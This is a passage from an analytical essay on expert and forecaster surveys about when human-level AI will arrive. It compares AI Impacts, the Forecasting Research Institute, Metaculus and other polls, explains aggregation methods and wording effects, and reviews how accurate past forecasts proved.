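AI Impacts published the fourth edition in September 2026, using answers it had collected in December 2024. The 50% date had moved to 2042, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. In eight years, the expected wait had shrunk from 45 years to 18. If researchers had kept to their original date, it would have shrunk to 37. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 responses (10%) and used 1,580 of them. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies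 are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it drew on.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records) and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked the panel about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median dates of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming such AI arrives before 2100. The experts' median chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that it exists was 80%. Since a median date of 2050 means a 50% chance by then under that assumption, multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance by 2050, so the experts' median without the assumption would be later. The 40% is approximate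 because the two medians may come from different people.

Forecasters on Metaculus give earlier dates. Their median forecast for AGI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. In July 2026, the site listed October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test against expert judges, assemble a complicated model car, and do well on set tests of knowledge and programming. These requirements are much less demanding than doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

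The most recent poll, and one of the smallest, is from October 2026, when the website Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought such AI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median answer is therefore about 2029, early in the three-to-five-year range. However, 52.4% thought such AI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

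| Source | Year of answers | What respondents dated | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie | 1972 | Intelligence at an adult human level | 2022 |
| Bainbridge | 2005 | Ability to build a machine equivalent to the brain | 2085 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | Most professions, as well as a typical person, if science continues | 2040 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply, if science continues | 2061 |
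| AI Impacts | 2022 | Same | 2060 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | 2024 | Same | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2026 | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in non-physical work, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| Metaculus | 2026 | One system passes four set tests | 2032 |
| Cybernews | 2026 | Wide range of intellectual tasks, as well as a trained person | About 2029 |

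The forecast dates do not move steadily in one direction, partly because the definitions differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts answered more than a year after AI Impacts' respondents and gave a later date, even though the event they were forecasting is easier because it excludes physical work. Something other than the definition must explain that gap, perhaps the choice of experts or the form of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, places the central estimates of prediction markets and of models based on computing power in the 2030s, earlier than those of the large surveys.

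### How many answers become one date

To combine individual answers into one date, Müller and Bostrom took the year by which each person saw a 50% chance of the event and reported the median. The neuroscientists' survey did the same. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the other answers are, so a sceptic who says 2150 has the same effect on it as one who says "never".

AI Impacts uses all three pairs of a year and a probability that each respondent gives, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. It fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to the three points to get that person's probability for every year. It then averages the curves of all the respondents and publishes the year in which the average reaches 50%.

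Suppose three people each think that AI has the same chance of arriving every year until it does, and give it a 50% chance of arriving within 10, 20 and 100 years respectively. The median answer is 20 years and the mean is about 43 years, while the average of their probability curves reaches 50% after about 23 years. If the most sceptical person changes "100 years" to "never", the median stays at 20 years, but the average curve reaches 50% after about 29 years and the mean is no longer defined.

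Because the forecasts are averages, a 10% chance by 2027 doesn't necessarily mean that a typical researcher put the chance at 10%. The average would be the same if one researcher in five put it at 50% and the rest put it at zero.

Surveying more people makes the average forecast more precise but not more accurate. The margin of error around AI Impacts' curve was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because about four times as many people took part, but individual forecasts still differed by decades.

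Low response rates are a smaller problem than they seem. Grace and colleagues cite a study of 199 surveys whose findings suggest a response rate of about 10% for invitation lists as long as theirs. They also checked whether people with unusual views were more likely to respond and found no sign of a bias that would change the results much. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. This makes it less likely that enthusiasts dominated the survey, but it also means most answers came from people who had given the subject limited thought.

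### All tasks and all occupations

The 2023 survey also asked some respondents when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 50% date for occupations should therefore be the same as the date for tasks, or slightly earlier. In every edition it was more than half a century later:

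| Answers from | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or bans. Those asked about occupations had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of obstacles that the word "task" does not bring to mind. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that people may have taken "occupation" to include more physical work, or may have estimated when employers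 would replace people, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

The form of the question also affects the forecasts. Half of the respondents named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that the event would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that could do every task, the first group's forecasts reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, and the second group's after 34 years, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups. Nobody knows which form gives more accurate forecasts.

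Müller and Bostrom asked only for the years by which fixed probabilities would be reached, which tends to produce earlier dates than asking for probabilities by fixed years. That could explain part of the difference between their date of 2040 and the 2061 from AI Impacts' survey a few years later, along with that survey's stricter definition. The neuroscientists also named years for fixed probabilities. If the effect is the same for emulation, asking them for probabilities by fixed years would have produced a date even later than 2125 for human emulation.

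Other panels have had trouble with wording. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of its panel would eventually choose each one as the best match. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) argued that even the slowest scenario described something close to AGI, so panel members who expected less had no suitable option. The question also asked for a forecast of the panel's votes, which may differ from the probability that a scenario comes true. Someone who is 60% confident of slow progress might expect 90% of the panel to vote for that scenario if progress does turn out to be slow.

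These effects make it risky to quote a predicted date from a survey without the question that was asked. None of the definitions exactly fits Pearson's prediction for 2015. Müller and Bostrom's "most professions" is probably the closest, because Pearson allowed for a few exceptions.

### Forecasts that have come due

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides some of the best evidence on accuracy. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast long-term dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and answered many short-range questions. By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

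On AI, both groups expected too little. They had forecast the best scores that AI systems would achieve by June 2025 on MATH (problems from mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). They had also estimated the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) summarised how likely they had thought the actual results:

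| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold standard at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, the specialists' Brier score would be 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95. Faster progress in language models lies behind all four results, so they are closer to one mistake than to four. Still, the superforecasters did worse than the specialists on all four. Superforecasters usually start from base rates, which works well when the world changes slowly but may have hurt them here.

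A later study by the same institute involved 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters. Most of the experts thought AI would not match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems until 2030, but it did so in early 2025.

AI Impacts' respondents may have made a larger error about mathematics. In 2023 they expected AI to be able to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 22 years, and to solve long-standing problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, in 27. If the AI solutions to unsolved problems announced by October 2026 are confirmed, AI took about three years to reach a milestone that respondents expected around 2050.

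The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert on the institute's own panel is substantially underestimating progress.

Some forecasts have also been too early. The median respondent in Michie's poll expected adult-level intelligence by 2022, but machines that year still fell short of it in many ways. AI Impacts asked about 18 narrow tasks in 2016, and by 2023 the expected dates for 15 of them had moved later, which suggests that the original respondents were too optimistic about those 15.

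In late 2024, an online survey asked people interested in AI to predict its progress in 2025. Epoch AI found that their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were also mostly close. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. These people had chosen to take part and generally expected fast progress, so they differed from the specialists of 2022. They were also predicting only one year ahead, when the best systems of 2025 were already in development.

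The group's success with benchmarks is weak evidence that it is right about human-level AI, and the two published accounts of the survey differ on the date it gave. AI Futures Project reports the group's median as 2030, while Epoch AI says the group's members expected human-level AI by 2040.

### From three years to 2050

The tournament tested forecasts made about three years ahead, but 2050 is 24 years away. Superforecasters are identified mostly by their accuracy on questions that close within about a year, and nobody has had feedback that quickly on forecasts about brain emulation.

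Since 2022, specialists and superforecasters have tended to underestimate how quickly machines would pass difficult tests. A reader could reasonably expect human-level AI earlier than forecast, but the record doesn't establish how much earlier. In the mathematics case, a 27-year wait may have shrunk to three. Shortening the institute's 24-year wait for human-level AI in the same proportion would bring it forward to about 2029, while the 15 tasks whose dates slipped after 2016 would justify a later date. Passing a test early is also weaker evidence than it appears, as the Winograd questions showed.

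Forecasters have no comparable record to correct from for uploading, because no forecast of an emulated animal from these surveys has reached its date. Progress on language models is evidence about emulation only to the extent that AI can speed up neuroscience. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do most scientific research by 2035. She thinks human emulation by 2050 has a 30% chance if it can and a 5% chance if it can't, so her overall estimate is 17.5%. If the recent errors persuade her to raise the chance of such AI to 80%, her estimate for emulation rises only to 25%. She would need evidence that AI can overcome the delays of laboratory work to go much higher.

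The neuroscientists' dates for smaller animals will provide a more direct test. Their median for the worm was 2045, while Schons expects an emulated fruit fly or larval zebrafish by about 2034. If he is right, most of the neuroscientists will have dated the far simpler worm at least a decade too late. That alone would not support the 2050 prediction. Their medians put 80 years between the worm and the human, so a worm in 2034 would still mean a human emulation in 2114 if the gap stayed the same. For the 2050 prediction to hold, success with a small animal would also have to shorten the later stages.
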